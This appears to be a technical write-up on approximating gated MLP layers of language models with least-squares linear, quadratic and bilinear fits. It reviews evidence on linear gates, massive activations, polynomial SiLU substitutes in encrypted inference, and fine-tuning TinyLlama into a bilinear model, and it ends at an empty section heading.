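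This regression needs the covariances among the variables in the list, which are moments of a Gaussian. Isserlis' theorem gives the average product of several centred Gaussian variables as a sum over all ways of pairing them up, where each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. The regression also needs the layer's covariance with every product, which requires averages of the form E[φ(z) x_k x_l]. Belrose and Rigg's master theorem reduces these from three-dimensional integrals to one-dimensional integrals of φ(z) times a power of z.

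The derivation for two variables takes a few lines. Let Z, Y₁ and Y₂ be jointly Gaussian, and regress each Y on Z:

Y_i = α_i + β_i Z + ε_i, with β_i = Cov(Z, Y_i)/Var(Z) and α_i = E[Y_i] − β_i E[Z].

The residuals ε₁ and ε₂ have mean zero and are uncorrelated with Z. Because all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the residuals are also independent of Z. Multiplying the two regressions gives

Y₁Y₂ = β₁β₂Z² + (α₁β₂ + α₂β₁)Z + α₁α₂ + ε₁ε₂ + (terms with a single residual).

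Now multiply by φ(Z) and average. The terms with a single residual vanish, and ε₁ε₂ contributes its average, the covariance of the residuals:

E[φ(Z)Y₁Y₂] = β₁β₂ E[φ(Z)Z²] + (α₁β₂ + α₂β₁) E[φ(Z)Z] + (α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂)) E[φ(Z)],

where Cov(ε₁, ε₂) = Cov(Y₁, Y₂) − Cov(Z, Y₁)Cov(Z, Y₂)/Var(Z).

The last bracket of Equation 16 in the paper has the product α₁α₂Cov(ε₁, ε₂) where it should have the sum α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂). To see that the product is wrong, let φ equal 1 everywhere, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the same standard normal variable, independent of Z. The left side is then E[Y₁²] = 1. The sum gives 0 + 1 = 1, but the product gives 0. α₁ and α₂ are zero whenever the inputs have mean zero, so code that uses the printed formula would lose the whole term. The general formula earlier in the same proof leads to the sum, so the misprint affects only the special case.

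The same steps work for a product of any number of variables. For n of them, the result contains powers of Z up to Zⁿ. (The printed statement of the theorem stops at n − 1, but the proof runs to n.)

### Extending the method to gated layers

In a gated neuron, the activation is φ(z)w, where w = v·x is the up projection. Both z and w are linear in x, so they are jointly Gaussian, and Stein's lemma gives the neuron's average activation:

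E[φ(z)w] = E[w]E[φ(z)] + Cov(z, w)E[φ′(z)].

For the linear fit, one also needs E[φ(z)w x_j]. That is the two-variable formula with Y₁ = w and Y₂ = x_j. For the quadratic fit, one needs E[φ(z)w x_j x_k], which has three variables besides z. If all means are zero, the formula for three variables is

E[φ(z)Y₁Y₂Y₃] = β₁β₂β₃ E[φ(z)z³] + (β₁C₂₃ + β₂C₁₃ + β₃C₁₂) E[φ(z)z],

where C_ij is the covariance of residuals i and j. Each neuron therefore needs only a handful of one-dimensional integrals, however long x is.

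### The best affine gate

Suppose a SwiGLU neuron's gate input is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. By Stein's lemma, the best affine approximation of the gate has slope E[SiLU′(z)]. Hu (2026), in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*, uses the identity

SiLU′(z) + SiLU′(−z) = 1

to design fast approximations for graphics processors. Positive and negative gate inputs of the same size are equally likely here, so the average slope is exactly 1/2, whatever σ is. The least-squares slope thus equals the Taylor slope. The identity also holds for GELU. In fact the distribution need not be Gaussian, since SiLU(z) − z/2 is an even function and is uncorrelated with z under any distribution symmetric about zero.

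The best line for SiLU is z/2 + a, where a = E[SiLU(z)]. This constant is positive because SiLU lies above z/2 everywhere except at zero. Direct calculation gives a = 0.21 for σ = 1, 0.61 for σ = 2 and 1.03 for σ = 3. For GELU, a = σ²/√(2π(1 + σ²)), which is 0.28 for σ = 1 and 1.14 for σ = 3.

With this gate, neuron a's activation becomes

½(g_a·x)(v_a·x) + E[SiLU(z_a)](v_a·x).

The new term is linear in x. The Taylor series has nothing like it, because SiLU is zero at z = 0.

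### Fitting the gate and fitting the layer

The best approximation of the gate isn't always the best approximation of the neuron. The neuron multiplies any gate error by w, so the best fit for the neuron minimises the average of (gate error)² × w². If z and w are uncorrelated Gaussian variables with mean zero, w² has the same average at every z and the two fits are the same. If they are correlated, w² tends to be larger where |z| is large, so errors there count for more. The best linear fit then keeps its slope of 1/2, but its constant rises to 0.21 + 0.35ρ² for σ = 1 and correlation ρ.

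Even that isn't the best quadratic function of x, because an affine gate can only multiply v·x by something. To find the best one, split the neuron into its even part, ½(g·x)(v·x), and the odd remainder. For inputs symmetric about zero, an even function and an odd function are uncorrelated, so one can fit the two parts separately. The even part is already quadratic and needs no approximation. The best quadratic for the remainder is linear, and for Gaussian inputs Stein's lemma gives its coefficients. The complete fit to neuron a is

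½(g_a·x)(v_a·x) + E[SiLU(z_a)](v_a·x) + Cov(z_a, w_a)E[SiLU″(z_a)](g_a·x).

Fitting the gate alone misses the last term. If the gate input z and the up input w both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the best fit on average is ½zw + 0.21w + 0.18z. The missing term, 0.18z, is nearly as large as the 0.21w that comes from the constant in the gate fit. It vanishes if z and w are uncorrelated.

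Least-squares fits add, so the best quadratic for the layer is the sum of the best quadratics for its neurons, each weighted by the neuron's down-projection column. For symmetric inputs, the quadratic part of this fit is exactly the bilinear layer with gate z/2. The fit therefore has the same interaction matrix Q and eigenvectors as the Taylor series, and adds only a linear term, which is the only part that depends on the input statistics.

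Gate inputs in a trained model need not average zero, however, and with a non-zero mean Q does change. Integrating by parts twice shows that, for any Gaussian input, the least-squares quadratic coefficients along an output direction are half the average of the layer's matrix of second derivatives. The Taylor series uses that matrix at a single point. Averaging the matrix gives each neuron its own slope E[SiLU′(z_a)] and can bring in the g_a g_aᵀ term that linear gates lack. The tensor rule from *CP-MLPs* uses the same Taylor coefficient for all neurons at each degree, but least-squares coefficients differ between neurons because each neuron's inputs have their own mean and spread.

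### What the fits explained on MNIST

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained an ungated ReLU network with one hidden layer to classify the digits, and saved copies of it throughout training to test whether networks learn functions of increasing degree. If they do, a linear approximation should fit well early in training and then get worse, and a quadratic one should get worse only later.

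The input distribution was a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each MNIST digit, with the means and covariances of the real classes. Samples from such a mixture are hard for people to distinguish from real digits, which is why MNIST suits the method. The formulas extend to mixtures because the covariance of a mixture is the average covariance within its components plus the covariance of the component means.

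This worked for the linear fit, but the quadratic fit took too much memory and computation even on MNIST. An image with 784 pixels has 307,720 distinct products of two pixels, and the covariance matrix of those products has about 95 billion entries, too many to fit on an H100 graphics card at 32-bit precision. Solving the regression takes time proportional to the sixth power of the number of pixels. Both problems disappear if the input is a standard Gaussian, because the covariance matrix is then diagonal. Belrose and Rigg therefore computed the quadratic in closed form for standard Gaussian inputs, then adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

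The same calculation for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers would involve 8.4 million products and a covariance matrix with 7 × 10¹³ entries. This problem arises only for mixtures of Gaussians. A change of variables turns any single Gaussian into a standard one, and the average second derivatives then give the quadratic coefficients without a large regression.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared error of an approximation divided by the variance of what it approximates. The linear FVU began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic FVU stayed nearly constant. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a phase in which the network learns to use second-order statistics of the images. In the first few hundred steps, both FVUs fell, as if the network were getting simpler. This early fall disappeared when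 Belrose and Rigg compared output probabilities by KL divergence instead, so it may reflect the choice of measure more than a change in the network.

At the end of training, the quadratic approximations still explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on samples from the Gaussian mixture, the distribution Belrose and Rigg had used to fit them. This figure doesn't show how well the quadratics match the network on real digits.

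The test on real images was an adversarial attack. The linear coefficients form a 784-by-10 matrix, which a singular value decomposition (SVD) splits into ten directions in pixel space, ordered by how strongly they affect the output. Belrose and Rigg removed the strongest directions from every test image and measured accuracy. The ReLU network's accuracy fell together with that of its approximations, dropping below 50% with four directions removed and to near chance with all ten removed, although people could still read the digits.

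These results are good evidence that the linear fit finds directions the network relies on, since the attack removed only 10 of 784 dimensions and never used the network's own gradients. But the attack used only the linear coefficients, so it doesn't test the quadratic ones, which correspond to an interaction matrix. Belrose and Rigg examine those visually. In their images, the leading eigenvector for the digit 3 came to resemble a 3 later in training than the linear coefficients did, and it developed visual artefacts once the network overfitted.

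### Polynomial fits on language models

Belrose and Rigg suggested applying their method to transformers next. Each of the d output coordinates of a feed-forward layer would have its own quadratic with d eigenvectors, and they hoped the resulting d² directions might separate features that share neurons. They acknowledged that the method can do little by itself where the best quadratic fits poorly, and recommended further training on real samples where the Gaussian assumption is too restrictive. A brief search found no published closed-form fit of this kind for a language model, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from regressions on samples.

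*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) fitted affine approximations to the ungated feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models, using 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text for each layer. It then replaced one layer at a time and measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In GPT-2 Large, the replacement raised perplexity by 0.38% to 3.7%, depending on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 513%. A linear term can therefore capture much of what some layers contribute to prediction, which is a reason to include the one that the Taylor series leaves out. However, these layers have no gates, and the effect of replacing several at once could be much larger.

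Higher-degree polynomials fit poorly in a related experiment. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the residuals of the best linear fits to GPT-2 Small layers. On the 10% of tokens with the largest residuals, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Grouping the tokens into clusters and fitting each cluster separately didn't help. Balogh concluded that the nonlinear part of these layers acts like a set of switches, which smooth polynomials cannot capture.

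The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. He compressed each input from 768 numbers to 50 before fitting, and a layer may depend on what the compression removed. A full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 coefficients, but he had only about 7,000 of the selected tokens for fitting. Poor results at degree 3 and above could therefore come from too little data. The quadratic fits had only 1,326 coefficients, so their failure is harder to dismiss, at least for the most nonlinear tokens.

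The available comparison for gated layers in pretrained models covers only approximations of the gate. Hu wrote SiLU as z/2 plus a polynomial in |z|, with limits on large inputs, and fitted degree-4 versions in two ways. One fit used least squares over a fixed interval, with the endpoints held exact, and the other minimised the largest error. When these replaced SiLU in the expert layers of Qwen3 30B-A3B, perplexity rose from 7.648 to 7.655 with least squares and to 7.651 with the other fit. In the dense layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the same replacements raised perplexity from 8.7 to 198 with least squares and to almost 300,000 with the other fit.

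Hu's layers use |z|, so they are not polynomials in x and have no tensor for an analyst to decompose. They do show that a good fit to the SiLU curve guarantees little. Hu fitted the curve over an interval, without weighting each gate input by how often it occurs in the model or by the size of the up projection that multiplies it.

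## How much of a trained layer's output does a linear gate keep?

If gate inputs follow a zero-mean Gaussian, replacing SiLU with z/2 keeps between half and nearly all of a neuron's mean-square output, depending on how widely the inputs spread. The figure for pretrained models is unknown. Searches found no published test that put a linear gate into Llama or Gemma and measured how much it degraded the model, though one may exist. Indirect evidence suggests that a slope of 1/2 for every neuron would work poorly in at least some layers.

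### Measuring what is lost

Write y for a SwiGLU layer's output and ŷ for the output of the same layer with a linear gate. For a layer's output, the fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = E‖ŷ − y‖² / E‖y − E[y]‖²,

where E averages over tokens. An exact copy scores 0, and a layer that returns the average output for every token scores 1. A bad enough approximation scores above 1. Cosine similarity is computed for each token as ŷ·y/(‖ŷ‖‖y‖) and then averaged. It compares directions and ignores lengths.

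The other two measures are the increases in the model's next-token loss when approximations replace one layer and when they replace all layers. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss.

These measures can disagree badly. If ŷ is exactly y/2 and y averages zero, the cosine is 1 but the FVU is 0.25. Outliers can also dominate the FVU. If one token in a hundred has an output 100 times as long as the others, it accounts for 99% of the total squared length, so an approximation could have an excellent FVU while getting every ordinary token wrong. An averaged cosine would reveal these errors because it weights every token equally.

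Neither measure accounts for what later layers do with the output. An error has no effect if it lies along a direction they don't use, so a large error can matter less than a small one along a direction they depend on. The increase in loss does reflect this, but it varies with the text and is little help in finding which part of the layer went wrong.

Replacing every layer does more damage than replacing one. If each of 32 replacements alone raises perplexity by 2%, and the increases in loss add up, replacing all 32 multiplies perplexity by 1.02³², or about 1.9. The increases need not add up, however, because an early layer's error enters the residual stream and changes the input to every later layer, so later replacements make their own errors on inputs the original model would not have produced.

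In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured how a disturbance travels through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model with SwiGLU layers. For each feed-forward layer they computed the Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in input into a change in output. The Jacobian's largest stretching factor exceeded 1 in every layer, and the average squared stretching of a random change exceeded 1 in all but the first few. RMSNorm counteracts this growth by removing the part of a disturbance that only changes the length of its input vector and dividing the rest by the vector's size. A small disturbance to the token embeddings grew quickly over the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and shrank towards the end. The same analysis on Phi-4-mini gave similar results.

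In the middle layers, the disturbance was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. Small errors therefore don't grow without limit within a forward pass. But a linear gate's error may not be small, and replacing all the gates adds a new error at every layer, so the proportional growth of a single tiny disturbance isn't enough to predict the result.

### A Gaussian baseline

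The following calculation is arithmetic about an idealised neuron, with no measurements from any model. Suppose the gate input z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the up projection w is independent of it and also has mean 0. The neuron's activation is SiLU(z)w. Write r(z) for the linear gate's error, (z/2)tanh(z/2). Because r is even, it is uncorrelated with z/2, so

E[SiLU(z)²] = σ²/4 + E[r(z)²].

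The variance of w multiplies every term and cancels. The linear gate therefore keeps the fraction

(σ²/4) / (σ²/4 + E[r(z)²])

of the activation's mean square. For σ = 1 this is 0.25/0.356, or about 70%. Adding the best constant, E[r(z)] = 0.21, removes 0.043 from the error and raises the figure to about 82%.

| Spread of gate inputs | Kept by z/2 | Kept by z/2 plus the best constant | Cosine for z/2 |
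|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 87% | 91% | 0.93 |
| σ = 1 | 70% | 82% | 0.84 |
| σ = 2 | 57% | 78% | 0.75 |
| Very wide | 50% | 82% | 0.71 |

When the gate inputs are spread very widely, half the gates are closed and the other half have slope 1, so a slope of 1/2 is off by 1/2 for both. The constant helps most here because the linear term misses |z|/2, which has a large average.

Because the activation averages zero in this baseline, the FVU is one minus the fraction kept. The cosine is the square root of that fraction, with the average taken over many neurons or tokens. The single-neuron figures also apply to a whole layer if the neurons' contributions are uncorrelated. If the contributions are correlated, the layer's figures could be higher or lower.

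The zero-mean assumption matters most. If two neurons have gate inputs with standard deviation 1 but means of 1 and −1, the squared error of z/2 averages 0.28 for both, because r is even. The first neuron's gate is mostly open and its output has a mean square of 1.48, so the linear gate keeps 81% of it. The second neuron's gate is mostly closed and its output has a mean square of only 0.087. The error is more than three times that, so deleting the neuron would do less harm than giving it a linear gate.

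In a layer built from equal numbers of both kinds of neuron, with up projections and down columns of the same size, a gate of z/2 keeps 64% of the output. If each neuron gets a slope and constant fitted to its own inputs, the layer keeps about 95% and is still a bilinear layer plus a linear term. A poor result for z/2 therefore wouldn't rule out a bilinear approximation, since the neurons might only need different slopes.

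### Gate inputs in trained models

Applying this calculation to Llama or Qwen requires the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's gate input. A search found no published table of these values for Llama, Mistral, Qwen or Gemma, so the evidence below is only partial.

The most direct evidence comes from very small models. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) trained SwiGLU language models with 9 million and 30 million parameters and counted how often gate inputs exceeded 0.88. Only 2.7% did in the smaller model and 5.0% in the larger, but these inputs supplied 49% and 55% of the total squared size of the activations after multiplication by the up projection. Above 0.88, the linear gate z/2 returns at most 71% of SiLU's value, so it would shrink these activations by at least 29%.

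A centred Gaussian with σ = 0.54 would also have 5% of its values above 0.88, and a linear gate would then keep about 85% of the output. A Gaussian with mean −1 and σ = 1.14 would have the same share above 0.88, but a linear gate would then be a worse approximation than removing the neuron. The share above a threshold can't distinguish these cases, so the means matter.

In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that in layer 8 of a much larger model, Qwen3-8B, the values SiLU(z)w have a sharp peak around zero and long tails, close to a Laplace distribution. When they kept only the 30% of neurons with the largest activations for each token, perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested.

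This histogram doesn't show whether the small activations come from gates that SiLU has closed or from gate inputs near zero. The product of two independent Gaussian variables also has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so a bilinear layer with ordinary Gaussian projections would produce a similar histogram. A linear gate would closely reproduce the small activations that come from gate inputs near zero, but it would turn those that come from closed gates into large spurious contributions.

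A linear gate works better for gate inputs slightly below zero. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) points out that researchers often treat Swish and GELU as if they were ReLU, and reports neurons for which this is clearly wrong because the gate input is weakly negative. At z = −0.5, SiLU gives −0.19, the linear gate gives −0.25, and ReLU gives 0, so a neuron that uses this region would lose less with a linear gate than with ReLU.

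How much of the output a linear gate keeps will also vary with depth. *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (2024) found spikes in input activations near the first and last layers of most models with gated layers, and none in models without gated layers. In the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, the mean square of SiLU(z) tended to rise towards the final layers. Larger activations don't prove that a gate is far from linear, but they are a reason to expect different results at different depths. A single average over all layers would hide those differences.

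### Tokens with massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first, have extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. Researchers have directly compared SiLU with a straight line on pretrained models only when studying these values, which are called massive activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to the second feed-forward layer, which writes them into the residual stream. The second-to-last feed-forward layer cancels them. For 1,024 sentences of web text, Sun and colleagues compared the gate vector in these two layers before and after SiLU. At the tokens with massive activations, its direction and length changed little. Because SiLU(z) ≈ z at those tokens, they could describe the layer's output there with quadratic forms.

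Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked whether this holds elsewhere in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They gave six models five sequences of five random tokens, without the usual start-of-text token, and examined the first token in the layer that creates the massive activations. The cosine in the table is between the vectors before and after SiLU, and the norm ratio is the length after SiLU divided by the length before. The last three columns are calculated from those two numbers. The first three rows are reference cases.

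| Gate or model | Cosine | Norm ratio | Best common slope | Error with that slope | Error with slope 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity gate, z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Taylor gate, z/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| SiLU on wide, centred inputs | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
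| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 9.8 |

The slope column is the cosine times the norm ratio, which equals Σ z_a SiLU(z_a) / Σ z_a², summed over neurons. This is the slope of the best-fit line through the origin. Since SiLU(z) is z·sigmoid(z), the slope is also the average of sigmoid(z_a) weighted by z_a², so it measures how far open the gates are. The errors are fractions of the squared length of SiLU's output, and they are approximate because Mao and colleagues report averages over the five sequences.

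Mao and colleagues conclude that only LLaMA-2-7B comes close to an identity gate. But a bilinear approximation doesn't need a slope of 1, because a common slope only rescales the interaction matrix. The cosine therefore matters more, and by that measure the DeepSeek model, a fine-tuned Llama, also fits fairly well. LLaMA-3.2-1B's numbers are close to the Gaussian baseline at σ = 1, which gives 0.84 and 0.60. At this token, its gates appear neither all open nor confined to the region near zero.

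In the two Qwen-based models, by contrast, the common slope of 0.04 means that almost all neurons with sizeable gate inputs are closed at the first token. A gate of z/2 would open them and produce a squared error about 10 or 16 times the squared length of the correct vector. Rescaling the gate can't fix this, since even the best common slope leaves more than 90% unexplained.

All of these figures describe the gate vector, in which every neuron counts equally, but the layer's output can behave differently. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the first token's normalised input has one coordinate of 8.8, while all the others are below 2 in magnitude. Mao and colleagues proved that as one coordinate grows, a SwiGLU layer's output approaches a quadratic function of it, to which only neurons with open gates contribute. From this layer's weights, they calculated that one neuron out of 8,192 accounts for 99.98% of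 the squared coefficients in that limit. If that neuron's gate is wide open, the output at this token is close to quadratic regardless of the other gates. The theorem also explains why using the same slope for every neuron goes wrong in the Qwen-based models, because a linear gate includes the closed neurons that the quadratic function leaves out.

This evidence covers only one unusual token per sequence, in one or two unusual layers. Inputs there are far larger than normal in certain coordinates, which pushes gates fully open or fully shut. Gate inputs for an ordinary word in a middle layer may be much nearer zero, so neither the good fit in LLaMA-2-7B nor the bad one in Qwen2.5-1.5B is strong evidence of how well a linear gate would fit there.

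### Changing the gate after training

Ge and colleagues came closest to a replacement test, although they altered only the positive side of SiLU. They made the changes in their trained models, with no further training. Capping the gate's response to positive inputs raised the next-token loss by 0.03 in the 9-million-parameter model and 0.12 in the 30-million-parameter one. Reducing the response smoothly raised the loss by 0.09 and 0.30, and removing the positive tail raised it by 0.40 and 0.96. The original losses were 5.73 and 3.55, so the 0.96 increase is a severe loss of quality.

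All three changes did more harm in the larger model, but two tiny models are too few to extrapolate to 8 billion parameters. A linear gate also differs from these changes because it halves the response to large positive inputs instead of flattening it, and adds a negative response that SiLU hardly has. When Ge and colleagues trained models from scratch with a gate that fades to zero on both sides, the final loss was within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's. A model evidently adapts to the gate it is trained with, so swapping the gate afterwards is a much harder test. Pearce and colleagues relied on fine-tuning to turn TinyLlama-1.1B into a bilinear model.

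Cryptographers have replaced SiLU with polynomials in full-size Llama models so that a server can run the models on encrypted text without decrypting it. The usual encryption scheme supports only addition and multiplication, so other functions have to be approximated by polynomials. Cryptographers normally use the minimax polynomial, which has the smallest worst-case error over a chosen interval.

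In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the largest gate input in each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers on a sample of text. For each layer, they extended the input range by 20% for safety and searched for the lowest polynomial degree that met an error limit.

| Largest allowed error in SiLU | Sum of degrees over 32 layers | Average degree | Perplexity |
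|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 12.67 |
| 0.00024 | 2,048 | 64 | 12.79 |
| 0.020 | 736 | 23 | 12.79 |

The perplexities come from only 1,016 tokens and include the effects of polynomial substitutes for softmax and RMSNorm as well as SiLU. Fan and colleagues ran these tests on unencrypted text, and their paper still has a placeholder for the encrypted model's perplexity. Even so, loosening the limit on SiLU's error about eightyfold, along with smaller relaxations elsewhere, made no visible difference to perplexity. Park and colleagues had also found the stricter limit safe for their encrypted Llama-2-7B, which Fan and colleagues build on.

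High-degree polynomials can therefore replace SiLU throughout a Llama model with little loss in performance. They are no use for tensor analysis, though, because a gate of degree 23 gives a layer of degree 24 in x. The paper doesn't report the range of the gate inputs, but the degrees allow a rough estimate. The worst-case error of a degree-d minimax polynomial for SiLU on an interval from −R to R shrinks roughly as e^(−πd/R), because the nearest singularities are at ±πi. At these error limits, average degrees of 23 and 64 would correspond to R of about 18 and 24. After removing the 20% margin, the largest gate inputs in a typical layer would be around 15 to 20.

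On an interval of ±18, the smallest possible worst-case error in approximating SiLU is 4.5 for a line and about 1.1 for a quadratic. Both are far above the limit of 0.020, but these are worst cases, and extreme inputs may be rare enough to matter little on average. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) stresses that a polynomial can be very inaccurate just outside its interval, so encrypted inference has to allow for extreme inputs. An analyst could exclude the tokens that produce them. Park and colleagues did something similar by placing a fixed prefix before the user's text, so that the tokens with the most extreme values fall in the prefix and need no encryption.

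Fan and colleagues also tested the effect of adding random noise to SiLU's output in every layer. Noise of up to 0.020, together with noise in the other operations, raised perplexity by no more than 0.001. Errors from a linear gate would probably do more damage than noise of the same size. Random errors in 14,336 neurons largely cancel when the down matrix adds them up, whereas the linear gate always errs in the same direction. Hu's polynomial gates ruined Qwen2.5 7B's predictions even though they followed the SiLU curve closely.

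### The missing experiment

A direct measurement would take little compute. The experimenter would run perhaps a million tokens of ordinary text once through Llama-3-8B and once through a Gemma model to cover GELU gates. For each of Llama's 458,752 neurons, they would record the mean and variance of the gate input and its correlation with the up projection. Those statistics would be enough to replace the guesses in the Gaussian baseline. Fan and colleagues found that the 99th percentile of the inputs to SiLU and the other curved functions was about the same on Wikipedia articles as on general web text, so one broad sample should mostly suffice.

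Computing the FVU of the gate z/2 doesn't require modifying the layer, because half the difference between the layer's outputs at x and −x is exactly the linear gate's error. The FVU should be reported for each layer, with and without the tokens that have massive activations, since those tokens alone could determine its value. Gemma 2 normalises the layer's output, so the comparison for that model should be made after normalisation.

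The experimenter would next compare three replacement gates: z/2, z/2 plus a constant for each neuron, and a line with its own slope and constant for each neuron. They would replace the gate in one layer at a time and measure the rise in loss, then replace the gates cumulatively from the first layer to the last, and again from last to first. The difference between the cumulative rise in loss and the sum of the separate rises would show how much the errors compound.

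Interpreting the numbers requires two controls. One replaces the layer with its average output, because a small rise in loss means little if removing the layer would also barely raise it. The other replaces the layer with the best affine map of x. Balogh's results for ungated layers suggest that such a map, which has no products of features, can sometimes do well. If a bilinear approximation only matched it, the result would not be evidence that the approximation's interaction matrices describe anything the model uses.

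## Can fine-tuning turn a pretrained model into a bilinear one?

Fine-tuning has turned one pretrained model, TinyLlama-1.1B, into a bilinear one. The conversion took a tiny fraction of the original training and raised the model's next-token loss by about 0.05, which makes its perplexity about 5% higher. Nobody seems to have checked whether the converted model computes its outputs in the same way as the original, so analysing it may not show how the original works.

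### Lowering β

The method, β annealing, lowers the β of the Swish gate from 1 to 0 during fine-tuning, so the weights can adjust while the gate straightens from SiLU to z/2. The series for Swish shows what happens on the way:

Swish_β(z) = z/2 + βz²/4 − β³z⁴/48 + …

Lowering β leaves the first term (the first-order Taylor gate) unchanged and shrinks all the others, the higher-order ones faster. For example, halving β halves the z² term and cuts the z⁴ term to an eighth.

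The exact formula for SiLU's error carries over too, as Swish_β(z) = z/2 + (z/2)tanh(βz/2). How far a gate has straightened therefore depends on the product βz, and large gate inputs lag behind small ones:

| Gate input | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.38 | −0.48 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 9.93 | 7.31 | 5 |
| −10 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −2.69 | −5 |

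If β falls at a constant rate, a gate with input 1 completes about half of its change by the midpoint of the schedule, while a gate with input 10 completes just over 1%. Nearly half of the change for input 10 happens in the last tenth of the schedule. Slowing the schedule as β approaches zero would probably make the change more gradual for neurons with large gate inputs.

Pearce and colleagues, who used this method on TinyLlama, call the gate at β = 0 linear without mentioning the factor of ½. The factor doesn't affect the eigenvectors, but a reader who takes "linear" to mean z and replaces SiLU with it would start fine-tuning with feed-forward outputs twice as large as those from z/2.

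Some retraining is unavoidable because a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output at x and −x, so no choice of G, V and D makes it match a SwiGLU layer for every input. Fine-tuning can at best find weights that match well enough on the inputs that text produces. Neurons with closed gates need the most retraining. A SwiGLU neuron outputs almost nothing when its gate input is strongly negative, but a bilinear neuron does so only when its gate input or up projection is close to zero. To bring the bilinear neuron's output back near zero, training has to make its gate or up row nearly orthogonal to those inputs, shrink its down column, or adjust other neurons to cancel its output.

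### The TinyLlama conversions

TinyLlama-1.1B is a small Llama-style model trained on 3 trillion tokens. It has 22 SwiGLU layers with 5,632 neurons each. In June 2024, Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned it in two ways on a single A40 graphics card, using text from FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages. They set β to 0 before the first step in one run and lowered it from 1 to 0 at a constant rate throughout the other. After about 105 million tokens, both runs had reached the same loss.

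So the abrupt switch did no lasting harm to the loss, and annealing gave no visible advantage. The comparison slightly disadvantages annealing, because the annealed model reached β = 0 only at the end and had no time to train with its final gate. Each method was also run only once.

The abrupt run began with an unmodified TinyLlama whose 22 layers all had the gate z/2. Its loss before any training would directly measure the damage that a linear gate does to a pretrained model. The paper's table gives only the losses after training, along with the loss of the original model (the perplexities here follow from the validation losses):

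| Model | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TinyLlama | – | 2.559 | 12.9 |
| Bilinear, 105M tokens | 2.310 | 2.450 | 11.6 |
| Bilinear, 500M tokens | 2.222 | 2.354 | 10.5 |
| SiLU kept, 105M tokens | 2.199 | 2.294 | 9.9 |

TinyLlama was originally trained on a different mix of text than FineWeb, so any fine-tuning on FineWeb would lower its loss there. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.265 even with the SiLU gates kept. That gain hides the damage from making the gates linear, which is visible only against a baseline given the same training. Without that baseline, in the last row of the table, linear gates would appear to improve the model.

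After 105 million tokens of fine-tuning, the bilinear model's loss was 0.156 higher than the fine-tuned baseline's, so its perplexity was about 17% higher. After 500 million tokens, the gap was 0.060, or about 6% in perplexity. The baseline in the second comparison was still trained on only 105 million tokens, but Pearce and colleagues report that it had already levelled off by then, while the bilinear model was still improving at 500 million. Training the baseline for longer would therefore probably not have widened the gap much.

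The second experiment by Pearce and colleagues had a cleaner design. They lowered β to 0 at a constant rate over the first 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million with β at 0. The baseline also had 400 million tokens of fine-tuning, with β fixed at 1. The bilinear model finished about 0.05 above the baseline, and the gap was still shrinking. They had enough compute for only one schedule and expected a better schedule and longer training to reduce the gap further.

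The two experiments agree well, and 400 million tokens is only about 0.013% of the number used in TinyLlama's original training. Fine-tuning therefore looks like a good way to get a working bilinear model with little additional training. However, the evidence comes from a single model, and quality is measured only by average loss on web text.

### Does the tuned model work in the same way?

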